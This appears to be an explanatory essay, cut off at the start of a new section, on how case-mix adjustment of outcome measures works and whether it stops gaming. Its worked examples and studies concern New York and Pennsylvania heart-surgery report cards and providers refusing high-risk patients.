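# Case-mix adjustment: can an outcome measure that allows for difficulty resist gaming?

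## How case-mix adjustment works and what it is meant to prevent

Case-mix adjustment is a statistical correction for differences in the cases that people or organisations handle, above all in how difficult those cases are. A hospital full of frail eighty-year-olds will lose more patients than one that mostly treats healthy forty-year-olds, however good its doctors are, and the correction is meant to remove that difference before anyone compares the two. Health researchers usually call it risk adjustment. Governments, insurers and professional bodies apply versions of it to surgeons, hospitals, health plans, schools and job training programmes, and some designers of AI benchmarks weight test tasks by difficulty for a similar reason.

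Suppose two heart surgeons work in a state that publishes raw death rates. Each operates on 100 patients in a year, and three of Surgeon A's patients die, compared with nine of Surgeon B's. A looks three times as safe on the list. The list doesn't show that half of B's patients were so ill that an average surgeon would lose one in five of them, compared with only ten of A's. The quickest way for B to move up the list is to stop operating on the sickest patients and send them to another surgeon or home. B's death rate would then drop to about 1% without any gain in skill, and some patients who could have benefited from an operation would not get one.

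### Goodhart's law and four ways to game a score

Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target. Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were adopting targets for the money supply. Each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the measures that the banks had picked were the worst affected. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

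In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and he credits others with bringing it into the social sciences. One of them was the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), contains the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was thinking of degree classes. The more a university expects its students to get an upper second, the less anyone can learn from that grade about a particular student.

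The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law in the mid-1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His law fits the surgeons better than Goodhart's because it covers harm to the work as well as to the statistic, and refusing a patient does more harm than a misleading table.

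Neither law explains how a measure goes wrong, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that Goodhart's law is one name for several distinct failures. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it stands for. People who are scored on their results can do this in four main ways.

Selection, or cream-skimming, is choosing which cases to take or keep. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs; the staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who needed the service most. The neglected clients were part of the eligible population (everyone the office could have served), but nobody's score counted them as failures. Upcoding is recording a case as harder than it is, or more fully than others would, so that the scorer makes more allowance for it. Medicare, the American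 federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, began to pay hospitals by diagnosis, and auditors then found hospitals assigning diagnoses that the medical records did not support. The chapter on risk adjustment in Smith, Mossialos and colleagues' *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement* describes this as a likely attempt to move patients into better-paid groups.

A provider can also exclude cases from the measure. Under a British payment scheme that started in 2004, family doctors could report a patient as an exception, which removed that patient from the calculation. There were good reasons for exceptions, such as terminal illness or an allergy, and no widespread abuse came to light, but 91 practices (1.1%) excluded more than 15% of their patients. Finally, people can improve what is scored and nothing else. Soviet planners got large nails when they judged a factory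 by weight and small ones when they judged it by number.

Case-mix adjustment is meant to reduce the incentive to select easy cases. It doesn't prevent people from meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, as in the story of the Soviet factory that met its quota with useless nails. It also creates an incentive for upcoding, or exaggerating how difficult cases are, because harder cases receive more credit.

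### From a patient's record to an expected number of deaths

To adjust death rates, an analyst first defines the outcome, usually death in hospital or within 30 days of the operation. According to the chapter in Smith and colleagues, the first question must be "risk of what?" Blood pressure and oxygen levels predict death in intensive care very well but would be of little use for predicting how satisfied people are with their health insurer.

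The analyst then chooses the adjusters, which are the recorded features of a case that the model will use to estimate its difficulty, such as age, main diagnosis, how advanced the disease is, other illnesses, and how well the patient can move about. A good adjuster affects the outcome and lies outside the provider's control. A code for cardiac arrest in the hospital record strongly predicts death, but the arrest may have happened on the ward after a mistake, and a model that uses the code would then count the hospital's own error as part of the case's difficulty. Researchers who reread more than 1,200 hospital records from California and Connecticut found that among surgical patients, 71% of the recorded cases of shock or cardiac and respiratory arrest had begun after admission. Since October 2008 Medicare has required hospitals to flag which diagnoses the patient already had on arrival,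 though there is some doubt about how accurate such flags are.

Cost also limits the choice of adjusters. Billing records are cheap and cover everyone, but they contain diagnosis codes and little about how severe the disease was. Clinical records show severity, but extracting it requires paying trained staff. Either source leaves some unmeasured difficulty, which is the part of a case's difficulty that the adjusters miss and that the person handling the case may be able to see.

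With the adjusters in hand, the analyst pools the cases of all providers and fits a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or do not. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the patient's probability of dying, each x is an adjuster (1 if the patient has kidney failure, say, and 0 if not), and each b is a coefficient that the computer estimates from the pooled cases. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1 whatever the adjusters add up to. Some invented coefficients show how it works. Let b₀ be −4.6. A patient with none of the listed conditions then has a total of −4.6, which converts to a risk of 1%. Add 1.5 for a badly weakened heart, 1.0 for an emergency operation and 0.7 for kidney failure, and the total rises to −1.4, a risk of about 20%.

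The model does not include who operated, so its prediction is the expected outcome for a patient treated by an average provider in the pool. The predicted risks of one surgeon's patients add up to the number of deaths expected if an average surgeon had treated them. Dividing the actual deaths by this total gives the observed-to-expected ratio. A ratio below 1 is better than the pool average, and a ratio above 1 is worse.

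Surgeon A has 90 patients at 1% risk and 10 at 20%, which gives 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 expected deaths. Surgeon B has 50 at 1% and 50 at 20%, which gives 0.5 + 10.0 = 10.5.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 1% risk | 90 | 50 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 10 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Observed deaths | 3 | 9 |
| Raw death rate | 3% | 9% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.03 | 0.86 |

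After adjustment, surgeon B ranks above surgeon A. A did about as well as an average surgeon would have done with the same patients, while B's patients were much harder to treat and B did somewhat better with them than an average surgeon would have.

American states that publish surgeons' results usually turn the ratio back into a percentage, because patients find a death rate easier to read. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula as the ratio multiplied by the statewide death rate. If 4% of such patients die statewide, A's adjusted rate is 4.1% and B's is 3.4%. The New York State Department of Health states in *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) that the aim is to assess hospitals and surgeons independently of how ill each patient was before the operation.

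B may well be no better than A. By chance alone, an average surgeon with B's patients would lose between about five and about sixteen of them in nineteen years out of twenty, so nine deaths against 10.5 expected is weak evidence of skill. The adjustment does show that the threefold gap in the raw rates was no evidence against B.

### Complexity weights

Besides dividing by expected deaths, a scorer can use a difficulty estimate to set a complexity weight, a multiplier that gives more credit or money for cases judged to be harder. Medicare has paid hospitals this way since 1983. It sorts each hospital stay into a diagnosis-related group, mainly by the principal diagnosis, any operation, and whether the patient had significant complications or other illnesses. Each group has a fixed relative weight, and a stay with a weight of 3 earns the hospital about three times as much as a stay with a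 weight of 1. Many countries, especially in Europe, now have their own versions.

An average surgeon can expect a ratio of 1 however sick the patients are, so the ratio gives that surgeon no reason to seek or avoid very sick patients. A weight, by contrast, raises the hospital's payment for a very sick patient, however well the treatment goes. Hospitals therefore have a reason to avoid sick patients if the payer sets the weights for them too low, and to seek out such patients, or record patients as sicker than they are, if the weights are too high.

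Both devices nonetheless depend on the same kind of estimate, which analysts build from recorded adjusters, though a payer may use it to forecast cost and a regulator to forecast deaths. If the record omits something that makes a case hard, the expected deaths and the weight are both too small, and if a doctor records a case as harder than it is, both are too large. Suppose Surgeon A records ten of the 1% patients as 20% patients. Expected deaths rise from 2.9 to 4.8, and the ratio falls from 1.03 to 0.63, though no patient's outcome has changed.

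### How good the difficulty estimate has to be

Statisticians check such a model mainly for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who will die from those who will survive. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will die.

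A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking of patients and the c-statistic would not change, but expected deaths would halve and every surgeon's ratio would double. A uniform error like this is easy to spot and correct, but an error confined to one group of patients does more damage. If the model puts 15% on patients whose true risk is 20%, an average surgeon with B's list can expect 10.5 deaths against a prediction of 8.0, a ratio of 1.31, and can get back to 1.00 by refusing all fifty of those patients. The surgeon again has a reason to refuse them, even though the system adjusts for difficulty and may well have a high c-statistic. Smith and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its summary statistics because these do not show how well it predicts for particular groups of patients. They add that a high c-statistic can even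 be a bad sign, when it comes from diagnoses that arose during the hospital stay.

The choice of model also affects rankings more than readers of a league table would guess. Iezzoni found that hospitals near the top of a death-rate ranking under one adjustment method could rank much lower under another. Other researchers use the term "case-mix fallacy" for the belief that adjusting for case mix makes a comparison unbiased.

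The ratio is unreliable when a surgeon has few patients. A surgeon who operates on 20 patients at 2% risk has 0.4 expected deaths, so one death makes the ratio 2.5 and no deaths make it 0. Analysts deal with this by shrinking each provider's score towards the average, most strongly where there is least data. One simple method adds the same number, say 10, to both the observed and the expected deaths. The surgeon with 20 patients then scores 1.06 with one death and 0.96 with none. Surgeon B, who has more expected deaths, stays further below 1, at 0.93. A fuller method, hierarchical regression, estimates all the providers together and uses the data to set how strongly to shrink. A study of quality measures at eight eye hospitals, *Mapping standard ophthalmic outcome sets to metrics currently reported*, calls this the gold standard for report cards and notes that it is rarely used.

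With shrinking, a small provider who really is dangerous will look nearly average for a long time. But shrinking also gives surgeons less reason to refuse patients for fear of what a single bad outcome will do to their published figures. One more death would raise Surgeon A's plain ratio from 1.03 to 1.38, but the shrunken ratio only from 1.01 to 1.09.

### The quarrel over hospital deaths in the 1860s

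People argued about how to compare hospitals' death rates long before they had the statistical methods to adjust for differences between patients. In 1863 Florence Nightingale published the third edition of her *Notes on Hospitals*, with a table of deaths at 106 English hospitals in 1861. The table, by the government statistician William Farr, gave a mortality of 90.84% for 24 London hospitals and an average of 13% for country hospitals. Nightingale took this as proof that big city hospitals were killing people. Iezzoni (1996) explains in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* that Farr had divided a whole year's deaths by the number of patients in the hospital on a single day, 8 April. A London patient stayed about a month, so many people used each bed during the year, but Farr's denominator counted only one of them. Others divided by everyone treated in the year and found a mortality of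 9.7% on the general wards of 14 London hospitals.

The medical press made fun of the arithmetic, and the London physician John Bristowe showed that the same method gave hospitals "recovery" rates of around 900%. But correcting the division did not answer a more serious objection, that some hospitals had much sicker patients than others. An anonymous critic wrote that no one could fairly compare the "apple-cheeked farm-laborers" of a country hospital, in for rheumatism and sore legs, with the worn-out workmen of Soho and Southwark. Bristowe asked whether Farr had overlooked this difference. Many provincial hospitals openly refused people who had tuberculosis or fever or were already dying, while the city hospitals took everyone.

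Two of the four forms of gaming were already visible. Country hospitals selected their patients, which made their death rates look better whatever the motive. Other hospitals moved deaths out of the count. Some left out patients who died within 24 hours of arriving, arguing that they were already dying. Nightingale complained that certain hospitals discharged hopeless cases, who died a day or two later in another hospital and raised that hospital's rate. Her critics wanted an allowance for difficulty, but regression models for estimating one were still many decades away, and the Statistical Society settled for a better denominator for the death rate.

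The first national attempt to use such models in public reporting went badly. In March 1986 Medicare released actual and predicted death rates for its patients at individual hospitals. The hospital with the most extreme result, where 87.6% of the patients had died against a prediction of 22.5%, was a hospice for the terminally ill. New York State began more narrowly in 1989, when it became the first jurisdiction to require public reporting of heart surgery results. Heart surgeons already kept detailed records of their patients' condition. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe New York's system as a model for later programmes elsewhere.

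### The claim that a fair allowance removes the reason to refuse

Many people who design such programmes expect adjustment to make comparisons fair and also to change whom providers are willing to treat. The eye-hospital study warns that without adjustment surgeons may turn away high-risk patients, and says that appropriate adjustment "can do much to allay these concerns". *Illustration of the Impact of Case-mix Adjustment*, a policy brief from Washington State's social services department (DSHS), calls for payment systems that do not discourage providers from taking on high-risk clients, and proposes case-mix adjustment as a way to set fairer standards.

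If case-mix adjustment is accurate, a surgeon gains nothing by refusing sick patients. If Surgeon A has exactly average skill, refusing the ten sickest patients cuts A's expected death rate under raw reporting from 2.9% to 1.0%. Under accurate adjustment, the refusal lowers both observed and expected deaths by two, so the ratio between them stays at 1.00. Early evidence suggested that New York's scores behaved this way. In *Assessment of coronary artery bypass graft surgery performance in New York* (1997), Hannan, Siu and Kumar calculated adjusted death rates for 31 hospitals and 87 surgeons from 1990 to 1992, separating patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% from the rest. Fifteen hospitals had a lower adjusted rate on all their patients than on their low-risk patients alone, and 41 surgeons did at least as well on all their patients as on their low-risk ones. Both figures are close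 to half, about what one would see if taking high-risk patients neither helped nor hurt.

That study tested the scores on patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, so it doesn't show what surgeons do with patients who look worse in person than on paper. Suppose that A's ten patients at 20% are actually five at 10% and five at 30%. The recorded adjusters cannot tell the two groups apart, but A can, from frailty, the state of the arteries or experience. If A refuses the five at 30%, the model predicts 1.9 deaths among the remaining 95 patients, but an average surgeon would have only 1.4. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths drops to 0.74, so A looks about a quarter better than average because A turned away patients the adjustment was supposed to protect.

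Surgeons' beliefs about the allowance also matter, because a surgeon who thinks it is too small will act as if it were. In a 2005 national survey of American general internists, 36% agreed strongly and 52% agreed somewhat that quality measures did not adequately adjust for patients' medical conditions. The claim under test is therefore that an allowance for difficulty removes the reason to avoid difficult cases if it is accurate and the people it scores trust it. If the claim holds anywhere, it should hold in heart bypass surgery, because Smith and colleagues count the adjustment method used there among the most thoroughly validated of any performance measure. Yet reports of refused patients first became notorious in bypass surgery.

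## Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania: published death rates and refused patients

In a coronary bypass, a surgeon uses a length of vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in the arteries of the heart. A cardiologist, or heart physician, usually decides which patients to refer for the operation. Most bypasses are planned, so the surgeon has time to study the case and can refuse it. The main alternative is angioplasty, a less drastic procedure in which a cardiologist opens the artery from the inside.

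On 5 December 1990 *The New York Times* published an adjusted death rate for every hospital in New York State that did bypass surgery. The state's health department had planned that release, but not the release of individual surgeons' results. *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, sued the department for those results, won, and published them in December 1991. From 1992 the state released both sets of figures every year. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) reports that a surgeon's score covered three years and that only surgeons with at least 200 operations in that time received one. A surgeon or hospital whose adjusted death rate was more than 150% above the state average faced a review, and the reviewers could ask for a halt to operations.

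Pennsylvania published its own figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Before 1994, New York and Pennsylvania were the only states with compulsory public report cards that used clinical details beyond the standard hospital discharge record. New York collected data on roughly 40 conditions for each patient, including diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks.

### Reasons to refuse that survive the adjustment

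*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might keep turning away sick patients even when the published death rate is adjusted for patients' illness. The simplest is that the surgeon can see differences in how sick patients are that the data don't record. For example, a form may correctly record that two patients have diabetes, while the surgeon can see that one has a far worse case.

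Surgeon B from the earlier example has 100 patients, 10.5 expected deaths and 9 actual deaths, a ratio of 0.857. A cardiologist now refers one more patient. The model puts the risk at 20%, but B examines the patient and judges that the true risk is 35%. Accepting adds 0.20 to B's expected deaths and, on average, 0.35 to the actual ones, so the ratio becomes 9.35 / 10.70 = 0.874. Refusing leaves it at 0.857. One such patient makes little difference, but accepting ten would bring B to 12.5 actual and 12.5 expected deaths, a ratio no better than average. The ratio doesn't include the patient's risk of dying without the operation. If that risk were 60%, refusal would be a terrible decision, but it would still give B the better ratio. Proposals to score surgeons against the counterfactual outcome try to correct this.

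Surgeons seem to act on risks that the models miss. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, a study of a single cardiac unit, found that surgeons had declined 12.8% of the patients referred to them, two thirds of these because an operation looked too dangerous. Many of the declined patients had low scores on EuroSCORE, a standard European estimate of surgical risk. Some of these may have been declined for other reasons, but the study's interpretation is that the surgeons relied on their own assessment because the score was inadequate for individual patients.

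Weak surgeons have a further reason to avoid hard cases if skill matters more in them. Suppose that Surgeon C loses 30% of hard cases, where an average surgeon would lose 20%, and 1.1% of easy cases, where an average surgeon would lose 1%. With B's patients, C would have about 15.6 deaths against 10.5 expected, a ratio of 1.48. With 100 easy patients, C would have 1.1 deaths against 1.0 expected, and nobody could tell C from an average surgeon on a year's results. C therefore gains by refusing the sick patients, even though the model in this example is exactly right about every patient. Accurate adjustment removes this incentive only for a surgeon of average skill.

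Dranove and colleagues also point to surgeons' fear of bad luck. If Surgeon A accepts another patient at 20% risk, there is a one-in-five chance that A's ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.29, and a four-in-five chance that it falls to 0.97. A patient at 1% risk will almost certainly leave it about where it was. The 20% patient barely changes the ratio on average, but a surgeon who expects a bad score to ruin their reputation and a good one to bring little benefit will prefer the 1% patient. Hard cases do make the ratio a little steadier over a whole year, because they add expected deaths. The 20% patient reduces the typical chance swing in A's ratio (its standard deviation) from 0.54 to 0.53, but that will probably reassure few surgeons who have just lost a patient.

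More detailed records would give the model more of the information the doctor has, but they would not reduce C's wish to hide or A's fear of a bad run.

### What surgeons told researchers

Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in the mid-1990s, and about half of them took part. According to Zhang, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on high-risk patients, and 59% of the cardiologists reported difficulty finding surgeons for such patients. The cardiologists' answers are stronger evidence because the report cards did not rate cardiologists, who were describing other people's refusals.

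Researchers asked New York surgeons to compare two patients with the same operative risk, one who needed a bypass and one with a torn aorta, the body's main artery. The state published death rates for bypass surgery but not for repairing a torn aorta. Leivaditis and colleagues report that 66% of the surgeons would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. However, a torn aorta usually kills quickly without surgery, and that alone would make many surgeons more willing to operate.

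Surgeons who dislike public ratings have a motive to say in surveys that ratings hurt patients, but some evidence of refusals comes from other sources. Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues found that the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio after publication began were sicker than the clinic's patients from other states, which suggests that some had failed to find a surgeon at home. Rachel Werner and colleagues found that the gap between black and white patients in access to bypass surgery widened in New York after the report cards came out. Doctors may use race to guess at risks that the form leaves out.

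### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

Surgical records don't include patients whom no surgeon accepts, so Dranove and colleagues started with people who had had a heart attack. These people go to hospital, usually the nearest one, before any surgeon decides whether to operate, so surgeons can't shape the group by choosing among its members. Heart-attack patients are also a large part of the population eligible for a bypass. In 1994, about one in six older heart-attack patients had one within a year.

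The researchers used Medicare claims from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.77 million older patients with a new heart attack and about 970,000 who had bypass surgery. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all states alike, such as better drugs. It assumes that without report cards, New York and Pennsylvania would have changed in the same way as the other states.

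They measured how ill patients were by adding up each patient's hospital bills for the year before. This measure is crude, since about seven in ten heart-attack patients had no such bills. But because the bills predate the treatment, a surgeon could not raise them by recording more illnesses on the day of the operation, as was possible with the state's risk factors.

| Average hospital spending in the year before | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
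|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart-attack patients were getting sicker at about the same pace everywhere, but bypass patients became markedly healthier in the two states with report cards and hardly changed elsewhere. After controlling for hospital characteristics such as size and ownership, the estimated fall in the severity of bypass patients was between 3.7% and 5.3%. The estimate depends on whether severity is measured by patients' earlier spending or their earlier days in hospital, and on whether New York's report cards are counted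 from 1991 or from 1993, when surgeons' names were on them.

In the two states, a heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, who were sicker, the bypass rate stayed about the same, and there were 1.5 to 1.7 fewer angioplasties per hundred patients than there would otherwise have been, from a base of under nine. Treatment also slowed, with fewer patients having any of the main procedures within a day of admission.

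Some of the sorting looked useful, if teaching hospitals are better at hard cases. After the report cards were introduced, teaching hospitals in the two states treated a larger share of severely ill heart-attack patients. Their bypass patients were about as sick as before, while other hospitals did bypasses on much healthier patients than before.

The net result was nonetheless bad for sicker patients. Their rate of readmission for heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by nearly half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if New York's report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but did not clearly change if the assumed date is 1991. Healthier patients gained very little from their extra operations. Hospital spending per patient rose by about 4%, although the increase is not statistically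 significant when the comparison is only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

The evidence that bypass patients became healthier is stronger than the evidence on the size of the harm. In the main comparison, sicker patients had slightly fewer angioplasties (a drop of less than two per hundred) and no fewer bypasses, yet they had about two more readmissions for heart failure per hundred. Even if every missing procedure had caused a readmission, delays and other changes in care would have to account for the rest. The comparison with the three nearby states is more plausible, with about three fewer procedures and about 1.5 more readmissions per hundred sicker patients, but that would still be a very large effect for each procedure missed. New York also began to collect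 angioplasty results in 1991, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*, so its cardiologists had a reason for caution unrelated to the bypass figures.

### Why studies of operated patients found an improvement

Other researchers had judged the same programme a success. In 1994 Edward Hannan's team reported that New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery had fallen 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, and that results had improved among good, average and poor providers. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues at Duke University used national Medicare data and found that the 30-day death rate had fallen by 0.7 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reported at the time that they also found no sign that New Yorkers had lost access to surgery.

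The published death rates covered only patients who had surgery. Suppose a state has 1,000 candidates for surgery. Of these, 900 have a 2% risk of dying from the operation. The other 100 have a 20% risk of dying with the operation and a 30% risk without it. Nothing in the state's records distinguishes the two groups, so the model assigns every patient the average surgical risk of 3.8%.

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse the riskiest 100 |
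|---|---|---|
| Deaths among operated patients | 38 of 1,000 | 18 of 900 |
| Adjusted death rate | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among refused patients | none refused | 30 of 100 |
| Deaths among all candidates | 38 | 48 |

The published rate almost halves, even though ten more people die. Dranove and colleagues checked whether something like this had happened by running their own method on bypass patients alone. One-year mortality now appeared to fall by about one percentage point, close to Peterson's result, and the harm to sicker patients mostly disappeared from the results. The same method, applied to the same states and years, therefore showed better or worse outcomes depending on which patients were included. Dranove and colleagues also found that the total number of operations had not fallen, but the mix of patients receiving them had changed.

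Recording more risk factors can also lower a hospital's adjusted death rate without better surgery, because each one raises the number of expected deaths. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that New York hospitals had recorded far more risk factors, such as chronic lung disease and heart failure, once the scoring began. Much of the extra recording could have been honest, since people fill in a form more carefully when someone uses it. But if records were patchy in an early year and full in a later one, part of the fall in the adjusted rate between them comes from the change in recording. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous year's hospital bills as their measure.

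Bypass surgery was also getting safer in places without report cards. William Ghali and colleagues found that the fall in New York's death rate between 1990 and 1992 was not significantly different from the fall in Massachusetts, which published no report cards in those years. Peterson's comparison with the rest of the country favoured New York, so the result depends heavily on which states New York is compared with. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, say that later reviews were mostly positive about public reporting, but that the studies differed so widely that the average is hard to interpret.

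### What happened at hospitals with bad scores

If fear of a bad score drives refusals, hospitals that have just received one should be among the first to refuse high-risk patients. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) tested this with New York data for 1991 to 1999. The state flags a hospital as high-mortality when its adjusted death rate is significantly worse than average. In the year after its first flag, a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or a tenth of its volume. The decline was among lower-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients did not fall. The hospital's adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.82% before the flag.

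This is the best evidence that the report cards did some good, and it goes against the idea that surgeons at exposed hospitals turned away the sick. Healthier patients, or their cardiologists, apparently avoided those hospitals, and the hospitals improved. This evidence does not contradict Dranove and colleagues, because Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals with one another. If surgeons across the state had become warier of sick patients at the same time, the comparison would not show it. Cutler and colleagues also note that they could not tell whether the missing patients had gone to other hospitals or gone without surgery.

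The fall in death rates probably overstates the improvement in care, too. Hospitals flagged for high mortality have often had some bad luck, so their rates would tend to fall the next year even if they changed nothing. The rate also counts only patients who had surgery, so refusing patients because of risks the adjustment misses would lower it. Still, some of the changes were real. Zhang retells the case of a hospital that investigated its poor results and found that its best surgeon was busy with planned operations, while two colleagues without good training in adult heart surgery did most of the urgent and difficult ones. The hospital hired another surgeon for the planned work, moved its best surgeon to the hard cases, and asked the other two to stop doing bypasses.

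The three surgeons with the highest adjusted death rates in the 1989–1991 scores did not appear in the next edition. Two had stopped doing bypass surgery for good, and the third had moved to a hospital that did few bypasses. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied New York's data for 1989 to 2002 and found, according to the medical news site MDedge, that ratings did not change hospitals' market share but that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising. Such departures would make the average surgeon better even if no patient read a report card. They would also give the remaining surgeons reason to worry about their scores.

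Zhang studied whether it matters if scores are given to hospitals or to individual surgeons. A hospital with a single score for all its surgeons has reason to send its sickest patients to its best surgeon. Once each surgeon has a score, the best surgeon may no longer want them. New York introduced hospital scores first and surgeon scores later, so she could compare the two. She took 10,282 patients who arrived as emergencies with a heart attack and had bypass surgery between 1986 and 1993. Because these patients had little choice of surgeon, she looked at whether the riskier ones got surgeons with lower adjusted death rates than other patients in the same hospital did.

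Across the whole state, neither hospital scores nor surgeon scores made a difference. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals compete hardest, matching improved in 1990 and 1991, when only hospital scores were published. The adjusted mortality of the surgeons who treated risky patients fell by about 0.2 percentage points relative to that of the surgeons who treated the rest. The gain disappeared in 1992 and 1993, when surgeons were named. The result fits the theory well, but it comes from one part of the state, and the improvement under hospital scores is smaller and less certain when the comparison is only with teaching hospitals elsewhere.

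### Angioplasty and the patients in shock

New York began publishing death rates for angioplasty in 1992, and several other states followed. It is easy to suspect doctors of avoiding risky patients, because some candidates for angioplasty are close to death when they arrive. In 2012 Karen Joynt and colleagues compared Medicare patients with heart attacks in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published such results, with patients in nearby states that did not. Patients in the reporting states were less likely to have an angioplasty, especially if their condition was most urgent, but overall death rates were no different. Either the doctors were mostly declining patients whom the procedure would not have saved, or the harm to some patients was too small to show up in the overall rate.

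The hardest cases are patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are too damaged to pump enough blood around the body. Doctors can give these patients a very high predicted risk, but the prediction is unreliable, and survival depends in large part on factors other than the skill of the person doing the angioplasty. From 2006 New York therefore excluded heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, and those with brain damage from lack of oxygen, from its published figures. The American College of Cardiology's *Should PCI Outcomes Be Publically Reported?* (2016) adds that in 2013 the American Heart Association called for excluding patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital.

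James McCabe and colleagues studied the effect of excluding heart-attack patients in shock from New York's public reporting. They looked at 45,977 such patients between 2002 and 2012, a quarter of them in New York and the rest in four comparison states. New York patients were 28% more likely to have an angioplasty after the exclusion than before it. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) gives the rise in the comparison states as 9%, so roughly two thirds of New York's increase went beyond the general trend. Deaths in hospital also fell faster in New York, and the trade magazine OR Manager's *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting improves outcomes* (2016) puts the fall there at 24%.

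These numbers are strong evidence that the published scores had been discouraging cardiologists from treating patients in shock. If the adjustment had already allowed fairly for those patients, and cardiologists had trusted it, removing them from the count should have changed nothing. New York's rate still stayed below that of the comparison states throughout. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* attributes the remaining gap to continued reluctance to treat the highest-risk patients. Cardiologists may not have trusted the exclusion to cover a patient whose shock was hard to prove, or they may have kept habits from the years when every death counted in their scores.

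An exclusion removes the reason to refuse a patient only if the patient clearly qualifies. Someone just short of shock still counts, is still very likely to die, and is now among the riskiest people left in the figures. The exclusion also gives hospitals a reason to record shock. Recording a patient as sicker normally increases the allowance made for risk, but recording a patient as in shock removes any death from the score altogether, however badly the procedure went. Because nobody publishes results for the excluded patients, treating them poorly doesn't hurt a hospital's public score.

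Generous labelling would also distort the evidence that the exclusion worked. Suppose a state has 100 patients in shock, of whom 40 have an angioplasty and 50 die. Doctors then start applying the label to 20 milder patients, of whom 14 have an angioplasty and 4 die. The angioplasty rate for "patients in shock" rises from 40% to 45% and the death rate falls from 50% to 45%, although no patient's treatment or outcome has changed. New York's figures moved in the same directions. McCabe's team adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which should remove some of this distortion, and a shift in labels would have to be very large to produce the whole effect. An audit of borderline cases could show how much of the improvement was real.

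### What New York publishes now

New York still publishes results for named hospitals and physicians in bypass surgery, heart-valve surgery and angioplasty. The University at Albany describes the reports as annual, but they come out years after the operations they cover. The state released its bypass figures for 1999 in September 2002, and the delay has not shortened since. In April 2023 the hospital group Northwell Health celebrated its place in a state report on patients discharged between 2017 and 2019, whose operations were by then three to six years old (*Northwell cardiac surgery cardiology programs rank among New York's best*).

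## Bowel cancer surgeons in England: published death rates without signs of avoidance

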